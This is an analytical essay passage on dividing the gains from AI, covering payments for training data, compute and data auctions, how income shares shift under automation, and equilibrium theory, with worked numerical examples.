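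The Shapley value doesn't distinguish between joining and staying out. If the company isn't counted, each of the 100 million people gets $99. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest including the AI developer as a contributor without whom the data is worth nothing. In the example with A, B and C under the old model, the developer would then take 59.2 and leave 40.8 for the other three. With 100 million similar people, it would take about 96 per cent, leaving each person around $3.60. That result assumes only one company can train the model. If rivals could train it equally well, they would be duplicates of one another, like A and B, and the contributors would receive more.

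Paying contributors for data can also change what else they earn. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both human work, such as photographs, and AI imitations. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to let the less successful of two creators sell enough to stay, because it loses her data if she leaves. If it does pay, the data payments alone are enough to keep her, so it can raise the price of human work and let AI take all her sales. Both creators end up better off in the model, and they earn more from their data as AI improves, though a creator who valued having an audience might not consider this an improvement. Customers are worse off because human work costs more and the platform can charge them the most they would pay for AI content.

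### Synthetic data

AI companies can also train on synthetic data, which a computer generates. If the company in the example makes its own version of A's and B's data, there are three near-duplicates instead of two. Under the old model, A and B each fall from 31.7 to 20.8, C rises slightly to 37.5, and the company collects 20.8 as a supplier of data.

Whether that is fair depends on where the synthetic data came from. If the company made it by having an AI system rewrite A's and B's work, it is claiming a share for copying. The formula can prevent this by treating the rewritten data as worthless unless the company also has A's or B's original. The copy then adds nothing in any order, and A and B get back their 31.7 each. This rule would require a record of what each generated text was based on. The method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues could help, because it can identify a source even when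 the wording has changed. In their tests, the original ranked about 32nd among some 320,000 training texts when compared with heavily rewritten versions of it, and about 142nd when compared with new text on a similar topic.

Some synthetic data has no human source to pay. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies models that learn first from program-generated patterns, such as sequences of matching brackets, and then from ordinary text. Learning from the patterns first still helped models with three billion parameters. Across three repetitions at that size, it usually improved retrieval of exact wording, while its effect on a grammar test ranged from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. The models still needed human text, so the patterns supplemented contributors' work but did not replace it.

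If synthetic data could replace people's data, the Shapley value would award people more than they could negotiate for themselves. Suppose the company could generate data worth 100 without A, B or C. It would lose nothing if all three left, yet the Shapley value would still give them a total of 59.2, because it counts the orders in which they arrive before the synthetic data. A law could require the company to pay that amount, but the company would have no commercial reason to agree to it and could avoid paying by not using their data.

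### Individual payments or an equal dividend

Individual payments could be very unequal. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated several designs and found that design choices that seemed harmless could concentrate the money on a few people or create gaps between demographic groups. Naggita and LaChance also warn that the scores may undervalue data from underrepresented groups. People who have never been online, like the farmer on $1,000 a year, would get nothing even if the scores were accurate.

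An equal dividend avoids these problems, but it might be small. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that a 1 per cent levy on India's digital economy would pay each resident 203 rupees a year, a little over $2. An existing Indian scheme pays 500 rupees a month to each household it covers, though it covers far fewer people. A higher levy would raise more, but the payment would no longer have much to do with data, because nobody needs to know whose text trained which model if everyone gets the same amount. A government could raise the money from profits or stock instead, as Senator Sanders proposes. Financial Express reports that he argues AI companies built their products on humanity's collective knowledge, but his fund would pay Americans as citizens, whether or not they wrote any of the training data.

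Unlike an equal dividend, individual payments give people a reason to produce more data. A newspaper that receives the same dividend whether or not it investigates anything may stop sending out reporters. But payments that follow measured contributions too closely can also discourage people. In the model of Luo and colleagues, creators who have lost their sales stay when they receive an equal share of the AI revenue, but weighting the shares by quality may drive away those whose data helps the AI least.

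Royalties and an equal dividend can be combined. Royalties suit new work from sources large enough to measure, such as newspapers and picture libraries, and need only be high enough for those sources to keep producing it. The vast stock of older and everyday text is better covered by an equal dividend, because individual scores there are mostly noise. If the programmer, the translator and the farmer received a quarter of their $120,000 as royalties in proportion to text and split the rest equally, they would get $52,500, $37,500 and $30,000 respectively.

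## What happens when AI decides what compute and data are worth

A share counted in compute or data is worth only what those inputs can earn, and better AI can change that suddenly. In the example of three data suppliers, C lost almost two thirds of a share when the company switched to a better model. Compute can gain or lose value in the same way.

### Derived demand

People want chip-hours to help produce things such as translations and diagnoses, so the demand for chip-hours comes from the demand for those things. Economists call this derived demand. A chip-hour's value therefore depends on how much work the best available AI can do with it and on what buyers will pay for that work.

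Suppose a chip-hour produces ten translations that sell for 50 cents each, and there are no other costs. The chip-hour is worth $5. A new model then raises the output to 20 translations. At the same price, the chip-hour would be worth $10. But with more translations for sale, the price will probably fall. At 25 cents the chip-hour is worth $5 again, and at 10 cents it is worth only $2, even though it produces twice as many translations as before.

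Anyone who buys a chip that will run for five years is therefore betting on how AI will progress over those years. A benchmark that puts a price on inputs depends on the same kind of bet. If a government gave one person $10,000 worth of chips and another $10,000 worth of access to data, it would treat them equally only if the buyers who set those prices had guessed correctly.

### Ana and Ben after a breakthrough

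In the equal-budget auction, compute and data each cost 1 token a unit. Ana bought 75 units of compute and 25 of data, and Ben bought 25 of compute and 75 of data. Suppose these were permanent rights, and a new AI system could then learn as much from a few patient records as the old one learned from thousands. With a fresh budget of 100 tokens, Ana would spend 95 on compute instead of 75, and Ben would spend 85 on compute instead of 25.

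Together they would spend 180 tokens on the 100 units of compute and 20 tokens on the 100 units of data.

| | Before the breakthrough | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Price of data | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Ana's bundle at those prices | 100 | 140 |
| Ben's bundle at those prices | 100 | 60 |

Ben's new spending fits the formula u = c^0.85 × d^0.15. By that formula, his own bundle is worth 29 to him and Ana's is worth 64, so he envies her. The division passed the envy test on the day of the sale but now fails it, even though Ben still has everything he bought and Ana did nothing to gain an advantage.

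A new auction would restore the balance by moving 22 units of compute from Ana to Ben and leaving their data unchanged. Ana would have about 53 units of compute and 25 of data, Ben would have 47 and 75, and each bundle would be worth about 51 to its owner. Ana would have good reason to object, since her old bundle was worth 71 to her. If both of them knew the odds of a breakthrough when they bought, her gain was what Dworkin called option luck, and she may have a right to keep it. Her claim is much weaker if nobody foresaw the breakthrough.

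AI also affects these prices through the agents that place the orders. If Ana's and Ben's agents mistakenly treated compute as that important, their bids would move prices just as far. A company that supplied the agents and also rented out compute would profit from the mistake. The benchmark would still be well defined, but the company could manipulate it without building a better AI.

### Where income goes after full automation

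Growiec and colleagues model how such changes could affect a whole economy. Output needs physical capital, K, which includes chips and robots as well as ordinary machines. It also needs thinking work, S, which people (H) or AI software (AI) can supply:

Y = [α × K^θ + (1 − α) × S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The number θ is negative, which means that neither thinking nor machines can produce much without the other. For example, a thousand brilliant engineers can't build much with one lathe. The number ω is negative while AI is only a tool that people use, and lies between 0 and 1 once AI can do every essential task without people.

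If inputs earn their marginal products, physical capital's share of income is α × (K/Y)^θ, where K is the stock of physical capital and Y is output. Because θ is negative, this share rises whenever output grows faster than the capital stock.

In a simple example, α and β are each one half, θ is −1 and ω is 1. The economy has 100 units of physical capital and 100 of human work, and only the amount of AI software grows.

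| Units of AI software | Output | Share of physical capital | Share of human work | Share of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 900 | 167 | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| 9,900 | 196 | 98% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

Software's share of income rises to about a quarter and then declines, because extra copies add little once every machine is busy. Growiec and colleagues also expect the rise to be temporary. In the limit, physical capital receives all income, leaving none for human work or AI software.

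This is why they rank a tax on language-model tokens as the least effective policy for reducing inequality in the long run. In the example, a 10 per cent tax on software's income raises 2.5 at both 100 and 900 units of software, but only 0.4 at 9,900. The same tax on the income of physical capital raises 5, 14 and 19 at those three levels. Software does no better if AI never learns to do every essential task, because people then remain the bottleneck and income ends up divided between them and the owners of machines.

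Physical capital's share approaches 100 per cent only if AI software outgrows machines indefinitely. If the economy in the example doubled its machines each time its supply of thinking work doubled, output would double and physical capital's share would stay the same. Growiec and colleagues themselves assume that machines and thinking work grow at the same rate in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a share that keeps rising to 100 per cent. The forecast that software's share will fall as hardware's rises is more believable than the forecast that it will fall to zero.

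The token tax in their model also falls only on income from software. In practice, the price of a token covers chips and electricity as well as the model. If 90 cents of each dollar spent on tokens paid for hardware and power, a tax on the full dollar would keep most of its base even if the software became free. The tax would still not cover the compute that companies use themselves. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing tokens when consumers buy them, but not when businesses use them in production. They would mostly avoid taxes on compute while people still consume most of what the economy makes, because these taxes discourage companies from building data centres.

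### Wages measured in compute

Restrepo's (2025) model in *We Won't be Missed* gives compute an even larger role. It assumes that researchers eventually learn how to do every kind of work with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work, likely including energy production, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, which may include live entertainment, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo proves that compute ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too.

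From then on, a worker is worth the compute they save. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q is the economy's compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that worker.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, ten chips could do the work of one worker, and each chip produces $2,000 a year. Each worker therefore earns $20,000 a year. With 1,000 chips, total output is $4 million and the workers receive half. With 99,000 chips, output is $200 million and the workers still earn $20,000 each, but their share has fallen to 1 per cent. Supplementary work would not pay more than the cost of the compute that could do it, because if it did, someone would automate it.

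In this economy, a fixed fraction of all compute ends up earning far more than a fixed amount. A worker who owns ten chips gets an extra $20,000 a year, however many chips other people build. A worker who owns a hundredth of all chips also starts with ten, but ends up with 990, which earn almost $2 million a year.

Better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages, because pay depends on how well AI does a particular job compared with all the others. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each chip would produce $4,000 instead of $2,000. Five chips could then replace a worker instead of ten, but the worker's wage would still be $20,000. If only translation needed half the compute, the value of a chip would barely change and a translator's wage would fall to about $10,000.

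Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a community without AI and produce what they used to. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are scarce too, the community has to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo answers that wages and income from land would still rise when added together, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But wages could fall even if that total rose, leaving tenants who own no land worse off.

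Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes how labour's share of income might stay above zero. It could settle at a very low level, perhaps under 5 per cent, or a few star entertainers could receive nearly all of it. In either case, typical wages would fall far behind total income.

### When scarcity moves to land and energy

Machines may not stay scarce either. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* suggests that physical capital might be the main constraint at first, and land and energy the lasting ones. Dividing up all the world's chips might then leave most of the income with whoever owned the land and power stations.

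This isn't bound to happen. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds that cheaper AI services raise land rents only if society ends up spending fewer resources on those services in total. In Song's model, the rent on land is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX),

where M is the economy's general resources, q is the cost of one unit of AI services, X is the quantity people buy, and β/γ is the ratio of what people spend on land to what they spend on other goods. (This β has nothing to do with the one in Growiec and colleagues' model.)

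Suppose a town has $100 million of general resources, uses $40 million of them to produce AI services, and spends equal amounts on land and other goods. The cost of AI services then falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Quantity of AI services people buy | Resources used for AI services | Land rent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in cost | $40 million | $60 million |
| 5 times as much | $20 million | $80 million |
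| 10 times as much | $40 million | $60 million |
| 20 times as much | $80 million | $20 million |

Landowners gain if people soon have all the AI they want, because people then use the money they save to bid for houses and beaches. Landowners lose if cheap AI leads people to use so much that it takes up more of the town's resources than before.

Compute can lose its rent for a similar reason. If people want only a certain amount of AI services, better AI lets a fixed stock of chips supply them with less and less help from other resources. The chips' rent equals the value of the other resources they save, which eventually falls to almost nothing. In Song's simulation, compute rent falls from 64 to nearly zero. In a second simulation, where chips limit how much AI anyone can have and people always want more, rent rises from 446 to 607. Both simulations use made-up economies, so only the directions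 of these changes matter.

Song's first case conflicts with the prediction that nearly all income will go to machines. The disagreement is about whether people or AI systems will keep finding uses for more computing once everyone has plenty. Nobody knows whether they will, and the value of a share set in compute would depend on it.

A share of land and energy would also be a bet, and probably a small one at first. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, a share that has shown little sign of rising. Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of energy and usable land. Taxing land still has the advantage that nobody can move it abroad, but assessors have to separate the value of the ground from the value of the data centre on it, the same problem Paine had with farms.

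### Adding old and new chips together

"A tenth of all capital" assumes that someone can add capital up. The economist Joan Robinson, at the University of Cambridge in England, complained in the 1950s that students learned to write K in their equations before they could ask "in what units K is measured". Her article began two decades of argument, mostly with economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which Cohen and Harcourt (2003) describe in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*

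Economists can add a lathe to a lorry only by adding their prices. But the price of a machine depends on the interest rate, because the machine earns its income over many years. In the simplest theory, the quantity of capital determines the interest rate. In 1962, Robinson's colleague Piero Sraffa asked what use this quantity was in explaining the interest rate if economists needed the interest rate to calculate it.

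Paul Samuelson, a leading American economist in the dispute, compared two methods of making champagne. In the first, 7 units of labour make brandy two periods before the champagne is ready. In the second, 2 units of labour make grape juice three periods before it is ready, and 6 more units shake the wine one period before. If r is the interest rate per period, the first method costs 7(1 + r)² and the second costs 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r).

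| Interest rate per period | Cost of the brandy method | Cost of the grape-juice method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 |

The brandy method is cheaper at interest rates below 50 per cent and above 100 per cent, and the grape juice method is cheaper in between. If producers always used more capital as interest fell, they would never return to a method they had abandoned. Samuelson conceded in 1966 that this simple theory did not hold in general.

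Chips raise the same difficulty. *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2018) restates a theorem that the economist Franklin Fisher published in 1965. In an economy where firms make interchangeable goods with their own machines, the machines add up to a single quantity only if the firms' technologies are identical apart from one efficiency factor. If a new chip did everything four times as fast as an old one and was otherwise the same, anyone could count it as four old chips.

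Suppose instead that the new chip is four times as fast as the old one at training models but only twice as fast at answering questions. Ana owns 200 old chips and Ben owns 80 new ones. For training, Ben's chips equal 320 old ones, so he has more compute than Ana. For answering questions, they equal 160, so he has less. Who has more compute depends on what customers want done, and a breakthrough in training methods could change the answer.

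When chips last for different lengths of time, their relative values depend on the interest rate. Suppose one chip will earn $3,000 at the end of the year and then wear out, while another will earn $1,000 a year for four years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, they are worth about $2,860 and $3,550 today. At 30 per cent, they are worth about $2,310 and $2,170, so the short-lived chip is worth more. If AI made investment profitable enough to raise interest rates that far, it would change the ranking of the chips it runs on.

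Later economists answered Robinson and Sraffa by giving each type of machine its own price and dropping the single total. Baqaee and Farhi do the same, and point out that different kinds of labour usually can't be added up either. An equal-budget auction already works this way, since it can sell old and new chips as separate lots. A rule that gives everyone a fraction can apply that fraction to each type of chip. Ana and Ben would each get 100 old chips and 40 new ones, and nobody would have to work out how much compute that was in total.

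The problem remains for forecasts that use a single measure of capital, K, including those of Growiec and colleagues, whose K combines chips, robots and buildings. Felipe and McCombie, in *The Aggregate Production Function*, complain that economists now ignore the old criticisms because equations of this type fit the data well. A good fit may be enough to predict that hardware owners will do well, but a law that promises people a fixed payment per unit of capital would have to define the unit.

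### Repeating the auction

The simplest way to deal with changing values is to sell rights that expire and repeat the auction when they do. If Ana and Ben had bought one year's use instead of permanent rights, the breakthrough would have upset the division only until the next auction.

Repeating the auction creates uncertainty. Ana would have 30 per cent less compute in the second year than in the first. If she had hired staff and designed experiments for 75 units, much of that spending would be wasted. More frequent auctions would end envy sooner but make planning harder, so yearly auctions might suit laboratories and weekly ones might suit casual users.

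Short leases also weaken the incentive to maintain what is leased. Someone who leases a medical database for a year has little reason to correct errors that will matter only to the next leaseholder. Somebody else would have to own and maintain the resources, and the organisers would have to check at every sale that each bidder was a different person. On the other hand, there would be no permanent rights for people in debt to sell.

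### Claims agreed in advance

Ana and Ben could instead settle beforehand who gets what in each possible outcome. Suppose they think a breakthrough is as likely as not. The organisers give each of them a single budget of 100 tokens and sell four kinds of claims: compute if there is a breakthrough, compute if there isn't, and the same two for data.

If both measure their well-being by the logarithm of what their bundle is worth to them, each spends 50 tokens on each outcome. Without a breakthrough, Ana gets 75 units of compute and 25 of data. With a breakthrough, she gets about 53 units of compute and 25 of data. Repeated auctions would give her the same bundles, but here she knows about the possible cut before she hires anyone. She can also spend tokens to reduce it. If she will need compute most after a breakthrough, she can spend 60 tokens on that outcome and 40 on the other.

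Real uncertainty about AI involves far more than one yes-or-no question. Twenty such questions have over a million combinations of answers, and each combination would need its own prices. Nobody would have thought to list some of the most important outcomes.

The claims would also need a neutral judge. If they depended on whether an AI system passed a certain test by December, a company that stood to lose could delay the release until January. As with the Windfall Clause, the largest payments would come due when the companies owing them were most powerful. Such agreements look practical for a few broad outcomes that are hard to fake, such as a large fall in labour's share of income.

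### Baskets of inputs

Nobody has to forecast prices if everyone owns the same fraction of everything. Half of all the compute and data is 50 units of each, which costs 100 tokens before the breakthrough and 50 × 1.80 + 50 × 0.20 = 100 tokens afterwards. Ana and Ben have identical baskets, so neither can envy the other, whatever the prices.

If Ana and Ben had to use the baskets as they were, they would lose the benefits of specialising. Before the breakthrough, each would have a bundle worth 50 instead of 57. But they can own the baskets permanently and rent units to each other one year at a time. Each then starts every year with half of the total wealth, as in a new equal-budget auction, and neither risks having bought the wrong input. This seems the best answer to their problem, as long as the basket contains everything that might become valuable.

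Equally dividing a basket that leaves something out can make people's overall shares less equal. In a simple case of Song's model, a person's share of the town's land and other goods is the average of their share of its land and their share of its other purchasing power. Suppose Ana owns 75 per cent of the land and has 25 per cent of the other purchasing power, while Ben has the reverse, so each can afford half of everything. A reform that divided only the land equally would cut Ana's overall share to 37.5 per cent and raise Ben's to 62.5 per cent.

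A basket of compute and data would therefore also need some claim on land, energy, and inputs not yet invented. Each addition makes the basket safer for its owners but gives people less reason to create the thing added. Adding land doesn't have this second effect, because landowners didn't create the land.

### Incomes tied to capital or output

A government could keep the basket in public accounts and pay people an income that follows the basket's value. In the example based on Growiec and colleagues' model, a payment of 10 per cent of physical capital's income would grow from 5 to 14 and then 19 as AI software multiplied, while a payment of 10 per cent of total output would grow from 10 to 17 and then 20.

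A payment tied to capital suits a government that finances it by taxing capital, because the revenue and the payments rise together. But if the scarce input turned out to be land or human work, people would be better off with a payment tied to output, which includes the income from every input. Tying the payment to the income from capital is easier than tying it to the amount of capital, because income is already measured in dollars, while measuring the amount requires a way to add old chips to new ones.

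Enforcement is the main weakness. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to hide capital or move it abroad, and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Each small change in the formula would look harmless. But if capital income grew by 20 per cent a year and the payment by 15, the payment would fall by more than half relative to capital income in 20 years.

The highest sensible tax rate depends on how much growth people are willing to give up. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4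 per cent. If the systems held $100 trillion of capital that grew by 10 per cent a year, a 4 per cent tax would raise $4 trillion and the stock would still grow by about 6 per cent. This assumes that the systems pay the tax.

### Capital that nobody can sell

Universal basic capital is the only policy in Growiec and colleagues' comparison that directly makes ownership more equal, and they consider it harder to evade than a tax. Trammell and Ho add that shareholders can collect their dividends wherever a company moves, whereas a government can tax only companies within its jurisdiction.

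The type of capital people get matters a great deal. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that property makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly in ordinary homes. A cheap house does not help produce AI or robots, so its owner may gain little from automation. Company stock should do much better, but 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022. The fastest-growing companies may be private, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. A grant of only publicly traded stocks might therefore miss a large part of the gains.

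Growiec and colleagues argue that this kind of grant keeps up with the growth of capital by itself, but this holds only under certain conditions. Suppose everyone receives $20,000 of stock that returns 5 per cent a year, and spends the $1,000 it earns each year. Their holding stays at $20,000, while an investor who starts with the same amount and reinvests a return of 8 per cent has about $201,000 after 30 years. To keep up, the public would have to reinvest part of its income, which means smaller payments now, or receive stock in every new company, which would discourage people from starting companies.

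The ban on selling has drawbacks of its own. Someone with an urgent medical bill couldn't sell their stock to pay it, and if the stock came from a single company, its holders couldn't get out if that company began to fail. The ban could instead allow people to exchange one stock for another but not to sell for cash. People could then leave a chip maker whose products had become obsolete, though the price of its stock would already have fallen. Growiec and colleagues point to a similar early design, the economy of coupons and mutual funds that Roemer proposed in 1994.

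## When the auction has one answer, several or none

Repeating the auction, or renting out units of a shared basket, works only if demand equals supply at some set of prices. A sceptic might call the idea circular, because people's shares depend on prices, and prices depend on what people can afford.

The dependence is real, but one equation can settle both sides of it. Suppose again that Ana owns 90 units of compute and 60 of data, and Ben owns 10 and 40. If a unit of data costs 1 and a unit of compute costs p, Ana's wealth is 90p + 60 and Ben's is 10p + 40. She spends three quarters of her wealth on compute and he spends a quarter of his, so together they spend

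¾ × (90p + 60) + ¼ × (10p + 40) = 70p + 55.

The 100 units of compute cost 100p. The buyers' wealth depends on p, and they spend exactly 100p when p is 55/30, or about 1.83. An equal-budget auction is even simpler, since everyone has 100 tokens whatever the prices.

Showing that a solution always exists takes more work. With two resources, people order too much compute when it is nearly free and too little when it is very expensive. If their orders change smoothly with the price, they must match the supply at some price in between. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, and separately Lionel McKenzie, extended the argument to any number of goods. Roughly, they imagined a rule that raises the price of anything people order too much of and lowers the other prices. By a mathematical theorem, the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged, and at those prices every market clears.

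The proof requires that goods can be divided and that people's orders don't jump when prices change slightly. Orders don't jump if people like mixtures, meaning that someone who likes two bundles equally likes a blend of them at least as much. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* that a solution exists even when people dislike some of the items or have had enough of them.

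### When the answer is unique

Ana and Ben's auction has one answer because each would also buy twice as much of everything if their budget doubled and prices stayed the same. Around 1960, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that when everyone buys this way, the equal-budget auction always produces the division with the highest product of utilities, where a person's utility is the value of their bundle to them. For Ana and Ben, that product is 57 × 57, or about 3,250, compared with 50 × 50, or 2,500, under an equal split.

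We can see why by taking the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum, and pricing each resource at what one more unit would add to that sum. At the best division, a unit must add the same amount whoever gets it, because otherwise moving it would raise the product. For Ana, another unit of compute adds 3/(4 × 75), or 0.01, and another unit of data adds 1/(4 × 25), also 0.01. Ben's figures are the same. At these prices each bundle of 100 units costs 1, so Ana and Ben have equal budgets. This happens because a bundle that is 1 per cent larger, in the same proportions, is worth 1 per cent more, which adds about 0.01 to the logarithm. One per cent of a bundle therefore costs about 0.01, and the whole bundle costs 1, whoever owns it.

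The same approach shows that each person's utility is the same in every division with the highest product. Suppose two divisions tied for the highest product at 3,600, one with utilities of 50 and 72 and the other with 72 and 50. A division halfway between them would give each person at least 61, for a product of at least 3,721, so neither of the first two had the highest product.

The auction may not determine each person's bundle. If Ana and Ben both considered a unit of data exactly as good as a unit of compute, the auction could end in any division that gave each of them 100 units in total. Each would be equally well off under all of these divisions, but Ana could get anywhere from none of the compute to all of it. The auction would therefore determine a benchmark measured in utility, but not one measured in chip-hours.

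Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider this the best practical argument for the auction, because most applied economic research assumes preferences of this kind. The result is odd for Dworkin, who wanted to divide resources without measuring welfare, because in these cases someone who knew only which combinations of utilities were possible could work out how well off the auction would leave everyone.

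### Several sets of prices

People often don't keep to the same proportions. A researcher who needs 80 hours with a medical database may have no use for an 81st. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) gives an example with limits like these. In a version scaled up to the usual 100 tokens and 100 units of each resource, Ana gets 1.3 points from each unit of compute, up to 80 units, and 0.45 from each unit of data. Ben gets 2 points from each unit of data, up to 80 units, and only 0.01 from each unit of compute, up to 30.

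| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Price of data | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Ana's bundle | 80 compute, 20 data | 70 compute, 20 data |
| Ben's bundle | 20 compute, 80 data | 30 compute, 80 data |
| Ana's points | 113 | 100 |
| Ben's points | 160.2 | 160.3 |

Both solutions clear the market, waste nothing and pass the envy test, and in each the prices lead to purchases that sustain them. In the first, Ben's data costs him 80 tokens, which leaves him 20 for compute. In the second, the same data costs 36 tokens, so he can easily afford 30 units of compute, though he hardly values them. His larger order keeps compute expensive. Compared with the first solution, Ana loses 13 points and Ben gains a tenth of a point.

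The gap can be far wider. In another of Garg and colleagues' examples, 999 people each want a different resource, and would also take a little of a 1,000th resource if they had money to spare. One more person wants only the 1,000th resource. If every resource costs the same, everyone spends their whole budget on their favourite and gets all of it. But if the first 999 resources are free, those 999 people get their favourites for nothing and spend their budgets on the last one, so the person who wants nothing else gets a thousandth of it.

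The survey *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) notes that such examples are easy to construct, although applied economists seem to regard them as pathological. They may not be rare in an auction of compute and data, where many tasks need a certain amount and no more.

The organisers could break the tie by choosing the division with the highest product of utilities. In both examples this picks the first solution (113 × 160.2 is about 18,100, compared with 16,030 for the second). The rule always uniquely determines everyone's utility, and a computer can find the answer quickly. But computer scientists doubt that there is a fast general method for finding market-clearing prices when people's wants have limits like Ana's and Ben's.

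The tie-breaker doesn't always choose one of the auction's own solutions, so it can leave some envy. Garg and colleagues prove that, even so, nobody values another person's bundle at more than twice their own. They also show that, for a broad class of preferences, everyone gets at least half of what they would get in the auction solution that suits them best. The tie-breaker also requires the organisers to know more about people's preferences. For the auction, they need to know only which bundle Ana prefers, but to calculate the product they also need to know how much better 80 units are for her than 40, which she could exaggerate.

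### Dividing burdens

AI will also bring burdens, such as noise from data centres and the dull work of checking AI output. An auction run in reverse can divide these. Each burden pays a number of tokens to whoever takes it on, and everyone must earn 100.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with two people and three unpleasant tasks, which could be checking translations, labelling images and working night shifts. Ana rates their unpleasantness at 1, 3 and 1 points, and Ben rates it at 2, 1 and 1. They can split a task between them, and the auction has four possible outcomes, each with different pay for the tasks.

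| Pay for checking, labelling and nights | Ana does | Ben does | Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50, 50 | Checking | Labelling and nights | 1 | 2 |
| 67, 67, 67 | Checking and half the nights | Labelling and half the nights | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50, 100, 50 | Checking and nights | Labelling | 2 | 1 |
| 40, 120, 40 | Checking, nights and a sixth of the labelling | The rest of the labelling | 2.5 | 0.83 |

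None of these is wasteful, and neither person envies the other in any of them. But Ana's burden in the last is two and a half times her burden in the first, and no lighter than if they had split every task in half.

When people divide benefits, the only solution is the division that maximizes the product of their utilities. When they divide burdens, solutions appear at peaks and troughs of the product of their burdens, and there can be many of both. Limits on what people want don't cause this, since each person's burden grows in proportion to the work. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes a family of cases with one more person than there are burdens, where the number of solutions roughly doubles with each extra person, so that eleven people dividing ten burdens have 1,023 solutions.

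Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the solution with the highest product of burdens, which almost always leaves a single answer. In the table, that is the solution that gives each person 1.5. But *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* proves that, with at least four people and two burdens, every rule that picks a single efficient, envy-free outcome must sometimes change its answer abruptly. A tiny change in how much Ben minds night shifts could then move a lot of work to somebody else, which gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

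A better remedy is to divide burdens together with benefits. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that the auction again gives each person only one possible utility if the package can leave everybody better off than receiving nothing. Suppose something worth 3 points to each person replaces the night shifts. Ana then does the checking, Ben the labelling, each takes half of the benefit, and both end up half a point ahead. A town that had to accept a data centre could likewise receive the centre's compute and noise in one settlement.

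### Training runs and other things that come whole

The auction can have no solution when a project needs a large minimum amount of a resource. Suppose Ana and Ben each want to train a model, which takes 60 units of compute. Fewer units are useless to them, and more add nothing. Each values a trained model as much as 150 units of data, and there are again 100 units each of compute and data.

If compute is cheap, both bidders order 60 units, which together exceed the supply. If it is expensive, neither orders any. When compute costs exactly 2.5 times as much as data, they are indifferent between training a model and buying data, but if only one of them trains, 40 units of compute are left over at a positive price. So no prices clear the market. No other efficient division is free of envy either, because whoever can't train a model would want to swap, even if they had all the data.

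More people would help. Suppose six people with these tastes share 300 units of each resource. A unit of compute costs about 1.43 tokens and a unit of data about 0.57. Five of them train a model and buy 25 units of data each, the sixth buys 175 units of data, and all six are equally well off. In a large population, any mismatch would be small compared with the total. But few organisations train the largest models, so the market for the biggest blocks of compute may look more like Ana and Ben's. *Equilibrium with non-convex preferences* (2025) gives exact conditions under which another two-person economy, where people have no taste for mixtures, has one solution or none.

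Ana and Ben could toss a coin for the compute and split the data. Neither would envy the other before the toss, but the loser would afterwards. They could also take turns, although waiting a year for compute may be a serious disadvantage when AI is changing quickly.

Items that can't be split raise the same difficulty. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) notes that with only two people and one such item, there may be no outcome free of envy. In *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Budish (2011) responded by making budgets slightly unequal, like those at the Wharton School, and letting orders differ from the supply by a small amount. Budish proved that such a solution always exists, however small the differences between budgets. The limit on the mismatch depends on the number of kinds of item and how many items each person takes, so it doesn't grow with the number of people.

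Under Budish's method, any envy would disappear if the other person gave up one item. That keeps envy small among students who each take five courses, but it doesn't help someone who envies another person for getting the year's only training slot. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* adds that the method can also be wasteful and unfair when judged by people's chances before the organisers draw the budgets. Finding even an approximate solution is hard in theory, according to *Matching Markets* (2021), although Wharton manages it in practice.

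### Data and models that many people can use

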